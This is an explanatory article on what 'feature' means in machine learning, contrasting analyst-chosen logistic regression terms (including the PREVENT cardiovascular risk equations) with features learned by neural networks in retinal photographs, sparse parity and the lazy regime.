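# What "feature" means in deep learning: terms specified in logistic regression and features learned by neural networks

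## Features in a regression equation and in a hidden layer

In machine learning, a feature is a measurable property of the thing a model makes predictions about, such as a patient's age, the size of a house, or the number of exclamation marks in an email. In older statistical models, a person picks these properties and writes them into an equation. A neural network consists of many small units of arithmetic in successive layers, and deep learning is the training of networks with many layers. Training adjusts the numbers inside the units until the network's outputs come close to the right answers. Training, rather than a person, determines what the units in the middle layers compute, and researchers call the results features as well.

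The word "feature" therefore covers both quantities that someone chose and quantities that someone has to discover. A statistician can list the features of her model, but the engineers who trained an image classifier or a language model cannot. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify those features by looking for the mechanisms inside trained networks. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025), most of the field treats features as the basic components of a network. Researchers disagree, however, about how to define a feature. Other open questions are how training produces features, whether they become more abstract from layer to layer, and whether they are the right units for explaining a network.

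### Terms that an analyst chooses

Logistic regression estimates the probability *p* that something is the case: that a patient will develop heart disease, say, or that a review is favourable. The analyst supplies the terms, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and the method finds a weight for each. With two terms the equation is

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". When the log-odds are zero, "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The number *b*, called the bias or intercept, is the log-odds when both terms are zero. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), converts the weighted sum on the right, *z*, back into a probability. Its output is always between 0 and 1.

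Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, score a short film review this way. The reviewer calls the film hokey and the writing second-rate, then asks why it was so enjoyable and praises the cast and the music. One term counts the words that appear on a list of positive words (3 in this review) and another does the same for negative words (2). The textbook's illustrative weights are 2.5 and −5.0, with a bias of 0.1, so these two terms on their own give

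*z* = 2.5 × 3 − 5.0 × 2 + 0.1 = −2.4, and *p* = 1 / (1 + e^2.4) ≈ 0.08

That is an 8% chance that the review is favourable, even though the reviewer plainly had a good time. The textbook's full example has four more terms: whether the word "no" appears, the number of first- and second-person pronouns, whether there is an exclamation mark, and the logarithm of the review's length. Together they add about 3.2 to the log-odds, nearly all of it from the length term, and raise the probability to 70%. The comparison is a little unfair to the short equation, because a model fitted with only two terms would have different weights. Still, the prediction can depend only on the terms the analyst thought to include.

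An analyst can make terms as complex as they like, such as age squared or age times blood pressure. For deciding whether a full stop ends a sentence, Jurafsky and Martin suggest a term that equals 1 only when the word is "St." and the word before it has a capital letter, as in a street name. The regression combines its terms in a weighted sum, so the analyst has to see the need for any curve or combination of variables and add a term for it.

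Each weight in the regression has a plain meaning. With the other terms held fixed, one more positive word adds 2.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 12. One more negative word divides the odds by about 148. The term "number of negative words" has a meaning before it is given a weight, and it would keep that meaning if the weight were zero.

Training adjusts the weights in repeated small steps. If *y* is the right answer (1 for favourable, 0 for unfavourable), the slope of the error with respect to a weight is (*p* − *y*) times the term attached to that weight, and each step moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Jurafsky and Martin work through one step for the two-term version, using a favourable review (*y* = 1) and a step size of 0.1. The weights and bias start at zero, so *p* = 0.5. After the step, the weight on positive words is 0.15, the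 weight on negative words is 0.10 and the bias is 0.05, which raises *p* to 0.67. The weight on negative words should be negative, but it went up because the only review so far was favourable and contained two negative words. More reviews would correct this. The error of a logistic regression is shaped like a single bowl, so training heads towards the same minimum wherever the weights start.

### Terms that training shapes

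A hidden layer sits between the inputs and the output. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a bias of its own and passes the result through a nonlinear function *g*. A common choice for *g*, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting value is the unit's activation, and the same word serves for the whole list of values that a layer produces for one input. If *h*(*x*) stands for that list, the network's prediction is

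*p* = sigmoid( *w* · *h*(*x*) )

where the dot means "multiply each activation by its weight and add up", with the bias folded in. This is the logistic regression from before. The only change is that *h*(*x*) has taken the place of *x*. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Neural Networks*, describe a classifier with one hidden layer in just these terms, as a standard logistic regression on "the features that the network develops". The same holds with more than two possible answers, where a function called softmax replaces the sigmoid and each answer gets its own set of weights. A language model's last step, which scores every word in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next word, is a regression of this kind with a very large number of answers.

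The nonlinear function lets a hidden unit stay near zero until some combination of inputs crosses a threshold, so the network can learn the kind of combined term that an analyst would otherwise have to specify. Without it, each hidden unit would be a weighted sum of the inputs, the output would be a weighted sum of those sums, and the network would be equivalent to an ordinary regression on *x*.

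He He (2021), in lecture slides at New York University, illustrates the contrast with a model that predicts a restaurant's popularity from facts such as price, number of dishes, number of seats and zip code. One could choose three intermediate features in advance (food quality, noise and whether people can walk there) and estimate each from the inputs. Or one could use three unlabelled hidden units instead and let training determine what they compute. The final formula has the same form either way, but in the first version a person can say what the intermediate quantities are.

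What allows training to settle it is that the error reaches the hidden weights too. Take a single path through the network: an input *x* reaches a hidden unit through a weight *u*, the unit computes *h* = *g*(*z*) from its total input *z*, and *h* reaches the output through a weight *w*. The slopes of the error *L* are

∂*L*/∂*w* = (*p* − *y*) · *h*  and  ∂*L*/∂*u* = (*p* − *y*) · *w* · *g*′(*z*) · *x*

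The first slope follows the regression rule, with *h* as the term. The second multiplies the same error, *p* − *y*, by how much the output depends on this unit (*w*), how strongly the unit reacts to a small change in its input (*g*′, which for a ReLU is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off) and the input *x* itself. Suppose *p* = 0.5, the right answer is 1, *x* = 3 and the unit is on. If *w* = 2, the slope is −3, and a step of size 0.1 raises *u* by 0.3. If *w* = −2, the same step lowers *u* by 0.3. One favourable review can therefore make a unit with a positive output weight respond more strongly to positive words and a unit with a negative output weight respond less. The output weight changes in the same step, so *h*(*x*) and *w* adjust to each other. In deeper networks, the calculation repeats layer by layer back towards the input, and each unit's slope includes the sum of the contributions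 from all the units it feeds into.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) set out this procedure, now called backpropagation, in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, and explained how it differed from earlier work. The perceptron, an earlier kind of network, also had "feature analysers" between input and output, but people fixed the connections into them by hand, so only the last step was learned. True hidden units have states that "are not specified by the task", so the training procedure has to determine when each should be active. They wrote that this amounts to deciding what the units should represent.

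A hidden unit therefore has no predefined meaning. Its output weight works like a coefficient in logistic regression, in that raising *h* by one raises the log-odds by *w*, but nobody has specified what *h* measures. The size of the weight doesn't help much, because doubling all the weights and the bias going into a ReLU unit and halving the weight going out leaves the network's predictions unchanged. A unit's position has no meaning either, since two units can trade places, along with all their weights, without affecting the output. Training must begin from small random weights, because hidden units that started out identical would receive identical corrections and stay identical. What each unit learns to do therefore depends partly on chance, and the units may end up with different roles in a second training run.

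### Vehicle and content

The best-known early case of someone finding a name for a hidden unit also involves reviews. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 hidden units on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte of text, roughly the next character, and it received no sentiment labels. The researchers then used logistic regression on its activations to classify reviews by sentiment, with a penalty suited to cases where most inputs are irrelevant, and one unit stood out. A simple cut-off on that unit alone classified 92.30% of a test set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units.

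The term "sentiment feature" could refer to either the unit or the sentiment it tracks. The philosopher Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, noticed that interpretability researchers use "feature" in both senses, sometimes within one paper. For example, an influential 2020 paper on image classifiers by Olah and colleagues describes features connected by weights, which places them inside the network, but also neurons that recognise "dog related features", which places them in the picture. Williams separates the two senses using a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The *vehicle* is the part of the network that carries the information, here one unit out of 4,096. The *content* is the property in the world or the input that the information is about, here how favourable the review is.

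Distinguishing a feature's content from its vehicle is useful because the same content can have different vehicles. If the network is retrained from a different random start, the same content might appear in another unit or be spread over several. Content can also be harder to identify than vehicle. Radford and colleagues describe their unit as tracking the *local* sentiment of the text as the network reads it, which differs slightly from the sentiment of the whole review. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, the regression on all 4,096 units improved by little more than one percentage point while the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. They suspected that a network trained on product reviews didn't represent hospitality or atmosphere well. The network may therefore represent something closer to how satisfied Amazon customers write. A high score on one test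 set doesn't settle what a network represents. Williams and colleagues raise the general form of this problem when they ask what makes an internal state represent cats rather than cat-shaped things.

A vehicle can also be a *direction*, which is a fixed weighting of all the units in a layer. Multiplying each unit's activation by its weight and adding the results gives one number, which can track a property that many units carry jointly. The sentiment unit is the special case in which every weight but one is zero. Researchers now mostly look for directions, partly because a network can store more properties than it has units.

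### Probes and interventions

To look for a direction, researchers commonly train a *linear probe*. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name. They take the activations *h* of some layer in a finished or half-trained network and fit

softmax( *Wh* + *b* )

to predict a label. That is a logistic regression whose terms are learned quantities, and each row of *W* is a direction. The probe has weights of its own, and its training never touches the network; Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. The regression that led Radford and colleagues to the sentiment unit was a probe in all but name.

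*LPASS* (2025), a study of language models that look for security flaws in code, uses the usual arrangement, with a probe after each layer trained to predict a simple characteristic known in advance, such as the number of lines in a piece of code. The terms in a probe come from the network, whereas in an ordinary logistic regression the analyst picks the terms and observes the outcome. Because the researcher chooses what a probe predicts, probing won't reveal a property that nobody thinks to test for.

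Probe scores are also easy to overinterpret. The pixels of a photograph already contain all the information the photograph holds about a lion, and later layers can't add any, so a probe measures how easy that information is to extract from a layer. A probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing. When Alain and Bengio probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across successive layers of random weights.

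A network may also carry information without using it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers make an *intervention*: they change an internal value and check whether the output changes as predicted. They can remove the value (ablation), replace it with the value from a different input (patching) or add something to it (steering). Radford and colleagues could test this easily because their network predicted the next character and so could also generate text. When they held the sentiment unit at 1, the network generated reviews with lines like "Best hammock ever!" With the unit at −1, it produced lines like "A waste of time and money." The control was imperfect, however. One review generated at −1 opens with "Great little item" before a complaint that it would not fit on the crib, so other parts of the network presumably also affected the tone.

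## Predicting heart disease: terms chosen by analysts and features found in eye photographs

Researchers have used logistic regression to predict heart disease since the 1960s, and they have changed the terms in their equations more than once. Much of the early work drew on the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of adults in Massachusetts. In 1962 the statistician Jerome Cornfield related coronary heart disease to two measurements, serum cholesterol and systolic blood pressure (the first number in a reading such as 120/80). In *A multivariate analysis of the risk of coronary heart disease in Framingham*, Truett, Cornfield and Kannel (1967) considered several risk factors together.

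*Multivariate prediction of coronary heart disease in the Western Collaborative Group Study* (1976) followed 3,154 initially healthy men who worked at ten Californian companies. Over eight and a half years, 257 of them developed coronary heart disease. The study's logistic model had seven terms: age, cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, hematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells), the result of an electrocardiogram, smoking and relative body weight.

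A decade later, *Coronary risk prediction in adults (the Framingham Heart Study)* (1987) kept age, total cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking from the earlier Framingham list. It also had terms for sex, an enlarged heart, glucose intolerance and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol, which is associated with lower risk, but none for hematocrit or weight. Fitting the seven-term equation could not have produced this one, because somebody had to suspect that HDL cholesterol mattered and measure it.

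### The PREVENT equations

The American Heart Association released its current equations, called PREVENT, in 2023. They estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease over the next 10 or 30 years for adults who don't yet have it. According to MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, the developers used data on about 3.3 million US adults to derive the equations and on another 3.3 million to check them. The published formula is

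risk = e^*x* / (1 + e^*x*)

where *x* is a weighted sum of terms. This is the sigmoid function written another way, so the finished equation has the form of a logistic regression. (The fitting was more elaborate, since the developers had to allow for people who die of something else first.)

The base equation for total cardiovascular disease, which covers coronary disease, stroke and heart failure, needs nine facts about a person. It has separate sets of coefficients for men and women. Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* that the nine facts turn into 19 coefficients. The extra ones come from feature engineering, which means building useful terms out of raw measurements.

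Blood pressure, for example, has two terms, one for values below 110 and one for values above. For a 55-year-old woman who takes no blood pressure drugs, each 20 points above 110 adds 0.36 to the log-odds. Below 110 the slope reverses, and a drop from 110 to 90 adds 0.24. Kidney function is measured by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which is roughly how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. It also has two terms, split at 60, the usual boundary for chronic kidney disease. For the same woman, a 15-point fall in eGFR adds 0.04 to the log-odds above 60 and 0.60 below it.

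Another eight terms are interactions, meaning products of two terms. Two let the effect of blood pressure or cholesterol differ for people on treatment. The other six multiply age by another risk factor, and mostly reduce that factor's effect in older people. For example, diabetes multiplies a woman's odds by about 2.4 at age 55 but by 1.4 at age 75.

A worked example comes with preventr, *An Implementation of the PREVENT and Pooled Cohort Equations* (2026), a software package by Martin Mayer. The patient is a woman of 50 with diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 160, for which she takes medication. She doesn't smoke or take statins. Her total cholesterol is 200 mg/dL, her HDL cholesterol is 45 and her eGFR is 90. The equation uses cholesterol in mmol/L, so 200 and 45 become 5.17 and 1.16. These are all the terms that aren't zero for her:

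| Term | Value | Coefficient | Contribution to *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −3.308 |
| Age: (50 − 55) / 10 | −0.5 | 0.794 | −0.397 |
| Non-HDL cholesterol: 5.17 − 1.16 − 3.5 | 0.508 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| HDL cholesterol: (1.16 − 1.3) / 0.3 | −0.454 | −0.161 | 0.073 |
| Blood pressure above 110: (160 − 130) / 20 | 1.5 | 0.360 | 0.540 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Blood pressure drugs | 1 | 0.315 | 0.315 |
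| Blood pressure × drugs | 1.5 | −0.066 | −0.100 |
| Age × blood pressure | −0.75 | −0.095 | 0.071 |
| Age × diabetes | −0.5 | −0.271 | 0.135 |
| Age × non-HDL cholesterol | −0.254 | −0.082 | 0.021 |
| Age × HDL cholesterol | 0.227 | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| **Total** | | | **−1.760** |

Her ten-year risk is therefore 1 / (1 + e^1.76), or 14.7%, which matches the package's output. Without the two diabetes rows (0.867 and 0.135), the total falls to −2.76 and the risk to 5.9%.

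The coefficients describe who tends to fall ill, not the effects of a treatment. In the model, taking blood pressure drugs adds 0.315 − 0.100, or about 0.22, to this woman's log-odds. Doctors prescribe the drugs to people whose blood pressure was already a problem, and the term partly reflects that history, so the increase is not a reason to stop taking them.

### What named terms make possible

Because each term has a name, people can argue over whether it belongs. According to a comparison in the American Heart Association's *PREVENT FAQs*, the equations that PREVENT replaced had separate coefficients for Black and White people, while PREVENT has no term for race. Before any fitting, the association's working group decided to exclude race because it regarded race as a social construct and worried that doctors would read a race term as a biological risk factor. Clinicians can instead add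 an index of social deprivation based on the patient's zip code.

The group also left out heart scans, partly because of their cost, and family history, because clinics record it inconsistently. The terms in a medical equation thus depend on what doctors routinely measure as well as on what predicts disease.

A named term is also easy to test, by fitting the equation with and without it. The optional terms in PREVENT are blood sugar over recent months, protein in the urine and the deprivation index. All three are sensible things to measure, but the equation ranked people by risk only slightly better when the developers added them together. The C-statistic, which measures this ranking on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose by 0.004 from 0.794 for women and by 0.005 from 0.757 for men.

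Even so, an equation with 19 coefficients is hard to grasp. Krishnan and colleagues, who include several of PREVENT's developers, judged that its estimates "may not be intuitive for clinicians or patients". They ran the equation on hypothetical people, changing one or two risk factors at a time. US guidelines use a ten-year risk of 7.5% as a threshold when deciding on blood pressure treatment. A woman with otherwise average readings first exceeds it at age 68, or at 43 if she has diabetes and moderate kidney disease. Researchers investigate neural networks in a similar way, by varying the input and recording the output, but with PREVENT anyone puzzled by a result can trace it to particular terms.

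The base equation has no term for having diabetes and kidney disease together. It adds their separate contributions, so for a woman of a given age, kidney disease raises the predicted odds by the same proportion whether or not she has diabetes. If the two conditions made each other worse, the equation could not represent that.

Even a coefficient with a name can be hard to interpret, because its value depends on the other terms in the equation. *Serum albumin combined with high-density lipoprotein cholesterol as a novel marker* (2025), a study of coronary heart disease, provides an example. When total cholesterol was the only term, each extra unit multiplied the odds of disease by 0.85, which makes cholesterol look mildly protective. In a regression with many other terms, the multiplier was 4.1. For low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol, the multiplier fell from 0.86 to 0.28.

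LDL cholesterol is a large part of total cholesterol, so the two measurements overlap. When the regression holds LDL fixed, any extra total cholesterol must be of another kind. Both regressions use the same blood test for total cholesterol, but its coefficient reflects a different comparison between patients in each.

### Age and sex from a photograph of the eye

A photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, shows small blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Eye specialists had already proposed some features of the vessels that might reflect heart health, such as their width, branching and twisting. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients, labelled with facts such as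 age and sex. The researchers didn't specify any of the vessel features, and the networks learned whatever features of the images helped to predict the labels. Each network had about 22 million adjustable numbers, and the researchers averaged the predictions of ten networks.

They tested the network on 12,026 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 patients from EyePACS, an American eye-screening service. In the British group, the predicted age was off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 years if the average age were guessed for everyone. For sex, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.97, meaning that the network's scores would put a randomly chosen man and woman in the right order 97% of the time. Poplin and colleagues noted that nobody had previously thought such information was present or measurable in retinal photographs.

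Other predictions were weaker. The average error for systolic blood pressure was 11.35 points, against 14.57 for always guessing the average, and the predictions levelled off above about 150, where accuracy matters a good deal. The AUC for smoking was 0.71. Predictions of body mass index were hardly better than guessing.

The researchers then tried to find out which parts of the photographs the networks were using. They trained a separate network for each prediction with a mechanism called soft attention, which gives some regions of the image more weight, and drew the weights as a heat map over the photograph. Three ophthalmologists looked at 100 maps for each risk factor, without knowing which factor each map was for, and recorded which parts of the eye were highlighted. Blood vessels were highlighted in 98% of the maps for systolic blood pressure and 95% of those for age. For sex, 78% of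 the maps highlighted the optic disc and 71% highlighted the vessels. For body mass index, 99% highlighted nothing specific.

These maps are fairly good evidence that blood vessels carry information about age and blood pressure, but much weaker evidence about the features of the original networks. A map marks a place in the image, and a vessel has many properties that a network could use, including its width, colour and sharpness of edges. The maps also came from smaller, less accurate networks, because the main ones had no attention mechanism, and a different network may rely on different features. Poplin and colleagues didn't try an intervention, such as narrowing the vessels in a photograph to see whether the predicted blood pressure changed. So they could locate some useful information, but could not name a single feature the way a cardiologist can name a term in PREVENT.

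The difference matters for a property like race, which PREVENT's developers could leave out by not writing a term for it. The retinal networks never received ethnicity as an input, but when Poplin and colleagues had the networks predict it from the photographs, they did so with moderate to good accuracy. A network that predicts heart disease from the same photographs could therefore use ethnicity without anyone choosing to include it. To rule that out, researchers would have to examine the network's activations and intervene on them.

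Later work has narrowed down the location somewhat. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) used software to extract the blood vessels from each photograph and gave a network only those. The network predicted high blood pressure with an AUC of 0.65, an improvement on its earlier performance. The layout of the vessels must therefore contain some of the relevant information, since the network had nothing else to go on. But a network trained on whole photographs might still rely on something else.

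### Whether learned features predict better

In the retinal study, Poplin and colleagues tested whether learned features predict heart disease better than terms chosen by analysts. They trained a network to predict major cardiac events, such as heart attacks, within five years of the photograph. They then compared its predictions with those based on ordinary facts about the same people and those from SCORE, a European risk calculator.

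| Information used | AUC for cardiac events (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Age alone | 0.66 (0.61–0.71) |
| Photograph | 0.70 (0.65–0.74) |
| Age, sex, blood pressure, body mass index and smoking | 0.72 (0.68–0.76) |
| The same five facts and the photograph | 0.73 (0.69–0.77) |
| SCORE | 0.72 (0.67–0.76) |
| SCORE and the photograph | 0.72 (0.67–0.76) |

The five facts predicted cardiac events about as well as the photograph did, and adding the photograph to them barely improved the predictions. Plausibly, the network had largely learned to detect the familiar risk factors, since the same kind of network could predict age, sex and (less accurately) blood pressure from the image. The data are too limited to show whether this explanation is right. Only 105 people in the test group had a cardiac event, which is why the intervals are so wide, and the network had only about 500 events to learn from.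 With many more, it might have learned to detect something that the five facts don't capture.

The case for learned features is much stronger when the input is an image. Each column in a table of patient records is already a meaningful quantity, so a network can mostly add only curves and interactions, some of which PREVENT's developers specified by hand. A single pixel of a photograph means very little. A logistic regression on pixels would give each position in the image a fixed weight, even though the vessels run through different positions in every eye. Training a network produced a formula for predicting a person's sex from those pixels, which nobody had known how to write.

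Photographs may also be easier to get than a full set of measurements. Poplin and colleagues cite an American registry of heart patients in which fewer than 30% had all the data needed for a ten-year risk score, mostly because cholesterol readings were missing. A slightly less accurate prediction from a photograph can still be useful for patients whose risk score can't be calculated.

Researchers can also combine the two approaches by choosing the terms themselves and training a network to measure them. *Integrating electrocardiogram and fundus images for early detection of cardiovascular diseases* (2025) describes a system by Cheung and colleagues that uses deep learning to measure the width of retinal vessels. Its measurements were related to age, blood pressure and smoking in much the same way as measurements people made with semi-automatic software. *CARDINAL Predicts Cardiovascular Risk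 From Non-contrast Cardiac CT* (2026), a study of heart scans, compares its learned model with PREVENT and with a baseline of six named measurements, including the volumes of the heart and the aorta and the amount of calcium in the coronary arteries. Software finds the organs in the scan, but the researchers chose to include the volume of the aorta.

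## Two small networks that find their own features: parity and family trees

Nobody could name the features of the retinal networks, but in much smaller problems people can work out which feature a network needs, watch it form during training and estimate how much computation the search takes. One such problem is parity, where the useful feature is a product of a few inputs. Another uses a pair of family trees, with which Geoffrey Hinton tested in 1986 whether a network could learn what matters about people when its input identified each person only by an arbitrary code.

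### Exclusive-or by hand

The exclusive-or of two inputs is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the four possible input pairs are equally common and a logistic regression starts with all its weights at zero, so that *p* = 0.5 for each pair. The table shows the starting error for each pair, along with the values of two hidden units discussed later.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *y* | *p* − *y* at the start | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ |
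|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

For the weight on *x*₁, the slope (error times *x*₁, added up over the rows) is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. The slope for *x*₂ is also zero, and so is the slope for the bias, because the four errors add up to zero. Training therefore never changes the weights or the bias. The overall error is bowl-shaped, so a point where every slope is zero is the lowest point, and the best this regression can do is answer 0.5 every time.

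Adding the product *x*₁*x*₂ as a third term solves the problem. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ equals *y* in every row, so multiplying it by 10 and subtracting 5 gives log-odds of −5 or 5, and probabilities of 0.7% or 99.3%. The new term is an interaction, like age times diabetes in PREVENT.

Two hidden units also solve it:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)  and  *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

The second unit is on only when both inputs are 1, so for these four inputs it computes the product term, and *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ equals *y*. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) explain in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that in a network without hidden units, the coding supplied from outside has to suffice. Hidden units can change which inputs resemble each other. Here (0, 1) and (1, 0) differ in both positions but produce identical activations, and a straight line can now separate them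 from the other two cases.

With these units in place, training can start to adjust the output weights. The slope for the weight on *h*₂ is 0.5, so the first step makes that weight negative, as the formula requires. The slope for the weight on *h*₁ is zero at first, but it turns negative once the prediction for (1, 1) falls below 0.5, and that weight then rises. This example assumes that the hidden weights are already right. A real network has to learn them, which takes more computation as the number of inputs grows.

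### Sparse parity

A parity function takes inputs that are each +1 or −1 and multiplies some of them together, so its value depends on whether an even or odd number of those are −1. With two inputs, it is exclusive-or in another notation. In *sparse* parity, only *k* of the *n* inputs matter, and which ones must be learned. With 50 inputs and *k* = 3, there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible three-way products, and one of them is the target function. A logistic regression with all 19,600 products as terms could represent the function, but if ten inputs mattered, it would need about 10 billion terms.

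In principle, 20 random examples are almost always enough to identify the right product. A wrong product matches each label half the time, so the expected number of wrong products that fit all 20 is about 0.02. The search is hard because a product containing two of the three right inputs matches the label exactly half the time, the same as one containing none, so there is no way to tell that a wrong guess was close.

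Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on this problem, using fresh random examples at every step. They included networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 ReLU units and small transformers, the type of network behind language models. With 10 to 30 inputs, of which two to four mattered, nearly every set-up reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs, given a suitable step size. The transformers and the smallest networks needed at least 16 examples per step to do this. In most set-ups the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The same thing happened with 50 inputs, of which three mattered.

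Barak and colleagues give several reasons to think that the network isn't guessing blindly during the long flat stretch. Blind guessing would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million trial runs finished anywhere near the start. The time a run took depended mostly on its random starting weights and much less on the examples it got. The weights also changed steadily while the error stayed flat, in a way they did not when the researchers trained on noise.

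The hidden progress comes from small differences between slopes. Take a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, so that it switches on when most inputs are +1. Training tries to make its output match the label, and the slope for the weight on input *x*ᵢ is then

−average of ( *y* · *x*ᵢ when the unit is on, 0 when it is off )

Suppose there are five inputs and the label is *x*₁*x*₂. For the relevant input *x*₁, the product *y* · *x*₁ reduces to *x*₂, because *x*₁ times itself is 1. For the irrelevant input *x*₃, the product *y* · *x*₃ is *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. A majority vote correlates more strongly with one of its inputs than with a product of three. Over the 32 possible inputs, the slope is −3/16 for each of the two relevant weights and +1/16 for each of the other three, so one step raises the relevant weights and slightly lowers the rest. The slopes distinguish the relevant inputs from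 the others even though a single ReLU unit can't compute the parity.

This difference shrinks quickly in larger problems. In the case Barak and colleagues analysed, it is of order *n* to the power −(*k* − 1)/2, so telling it apart from chance takes about *n* to the power *k* − 1 examples. The relevant inputs stand out after a single step if the batch contains enough examples; otherwise, the network has to build up the same evidence over many steps.

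*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) explains why the error can stay flat during this time. In a two-layer network that starts with very small weights, a unit's direction changes much faster than its size. While the unit is turning towards a useful direction, it is too small to affect the output. Once it has turned far enough, it grows rapidly and the error drops. This account is an approximation, proved exact only for one simplified type of network as the starting weights shrink to zero. It also predicted the order and timing of the drops well in several other types.

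The search still takes a lot of computation when a network does it. In the experiments, the number of training steps grew roughly as *n* to a power proportional to *k*. That is close to the theoretical minimum for statistical query algorithms, which learn only from noisy averages over examples and need on the order of *n* to the power *k* such averages. Gradient descent works much like these algorithms, since each slope is an average. Gaussian elimination, an exact algebraic method, can find a parity far more quickly when every label is correct. When some labels are wrong, researchers believe that every method needs an amount of computation that grows in a similar way.

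The problem is harder still when there is no limit on how many inputs matter. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that, for ReLU networks whose width is proportional to *n*, gradient descent cannot learn some targets in a polynomial number of steps. This is a worst-case result, and most targets may be much easier. It also covers only gradient descent that uses exact averages rather than small random batches.

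Ten hidden units can take the place of 19,600 terms, and no one has to write out the candidates. Barak and colleagues also give a theorem that, for any fixed list of features, a linear model on the list will fail to fit some sparse parity unless the list is very long or the model's coefficients are very large. The number of possible products sets the scale for both. A small network that succeeds must therefore have changed its features to suit the particular parity.

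### The lazy regime

Theorists of deep learning use "feature learning" for a change of this kind, and they define it by contrast with a network that doesn't change its features. Let θ stand for all the weights of a network and θ₀ for their starting values. If the weights move only slightly, the network's output for an input *x* is approximately

*f*(*x*; θ) ≈ *f*(*x*; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇*f*(*x*; θ₀)

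The last factor is a list of slopes, one per weight, giving how much the output for *x* would change if that weight changed. These slopes depend on the random starting weights, and training doesn't alter them. They therefore serve as the terms in a regression, with the changes in the weights, θ − θ₀, as the coefficients. The network has as many fixed features as it has weights, and they are set at random rather than chosen by an analyst.

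This is the *lazy* or *kernel* regime. A kernel is a formula for how similar two inputs are, found by multiplying their lists of features entry by entry and adding the products. Kernel regression predicts from these similarities alone, so it can use infinitely many features without writing them out. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) describes when the approximation holds. In a very wide network whose weights start at the standard scale, the weights barely move, and at infinite width training is exactly a kernel regression.

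A lazy network does badly on sparse parity. Ganguli and Constantinescu show that with *d* inputs, its kernel needs on the order of *d* to the power *k* examples, which is 810,000 for 30 inputs and *k* = 4. They also compared the kernel with an ordinary trained network of 512 hidden units. In the table, an error of 1 means the model did no better than predicting the average every time.

| Inputs | Inputs that matter | Training examples | Kernel's error | Trained network's error |
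|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.07 | 0.0003 |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 3 | 5,000 | 1.02 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.09 | 0.07 |

The network's advantage depends on the target. When the target was a smooth wave, the kernel did about as well as the network with little data and better with 5,000 examples. Training also fails to find some targets that a network can represent. A small, deep network can produce a sawtooth with many teeth, but once the target needed about five layers, none of the networks that Ganguli and Constantinescu trained did better than predicting the average.

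The distinction between lazy and feature-learning networks is not entirely sharp either. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, point out that widening a layer shrinks the change in each unit but also adds units. In their experiments, the total change across the last hidden layer did not vanish. Each unit may therefore barely change while the layer as a whole still changes how it represents the inputs.

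### An advantage for every distribution of inputs

The parity experiments use inputs in which every combination of bits is equally likely. Earlier proofs that learned features outperform fixed ones also assumed particular input distributions. Feldman and colleagues asked in 2026 whether the advantage would remain if the network had to succeed under every distribution. They measure what fixed features can do by the *dimension complexity* of a class of functions. This is the smallest number of fixed features needed to write every function in the class as a weighted sum with a cut-off, as in logistic regression. The version of the question in *VALG* (2026), a description of an AI system for research on machine learning theory, is whether this number is always at most a constant times the number of weights times the number of training steps when the network succeeds under every distribution.

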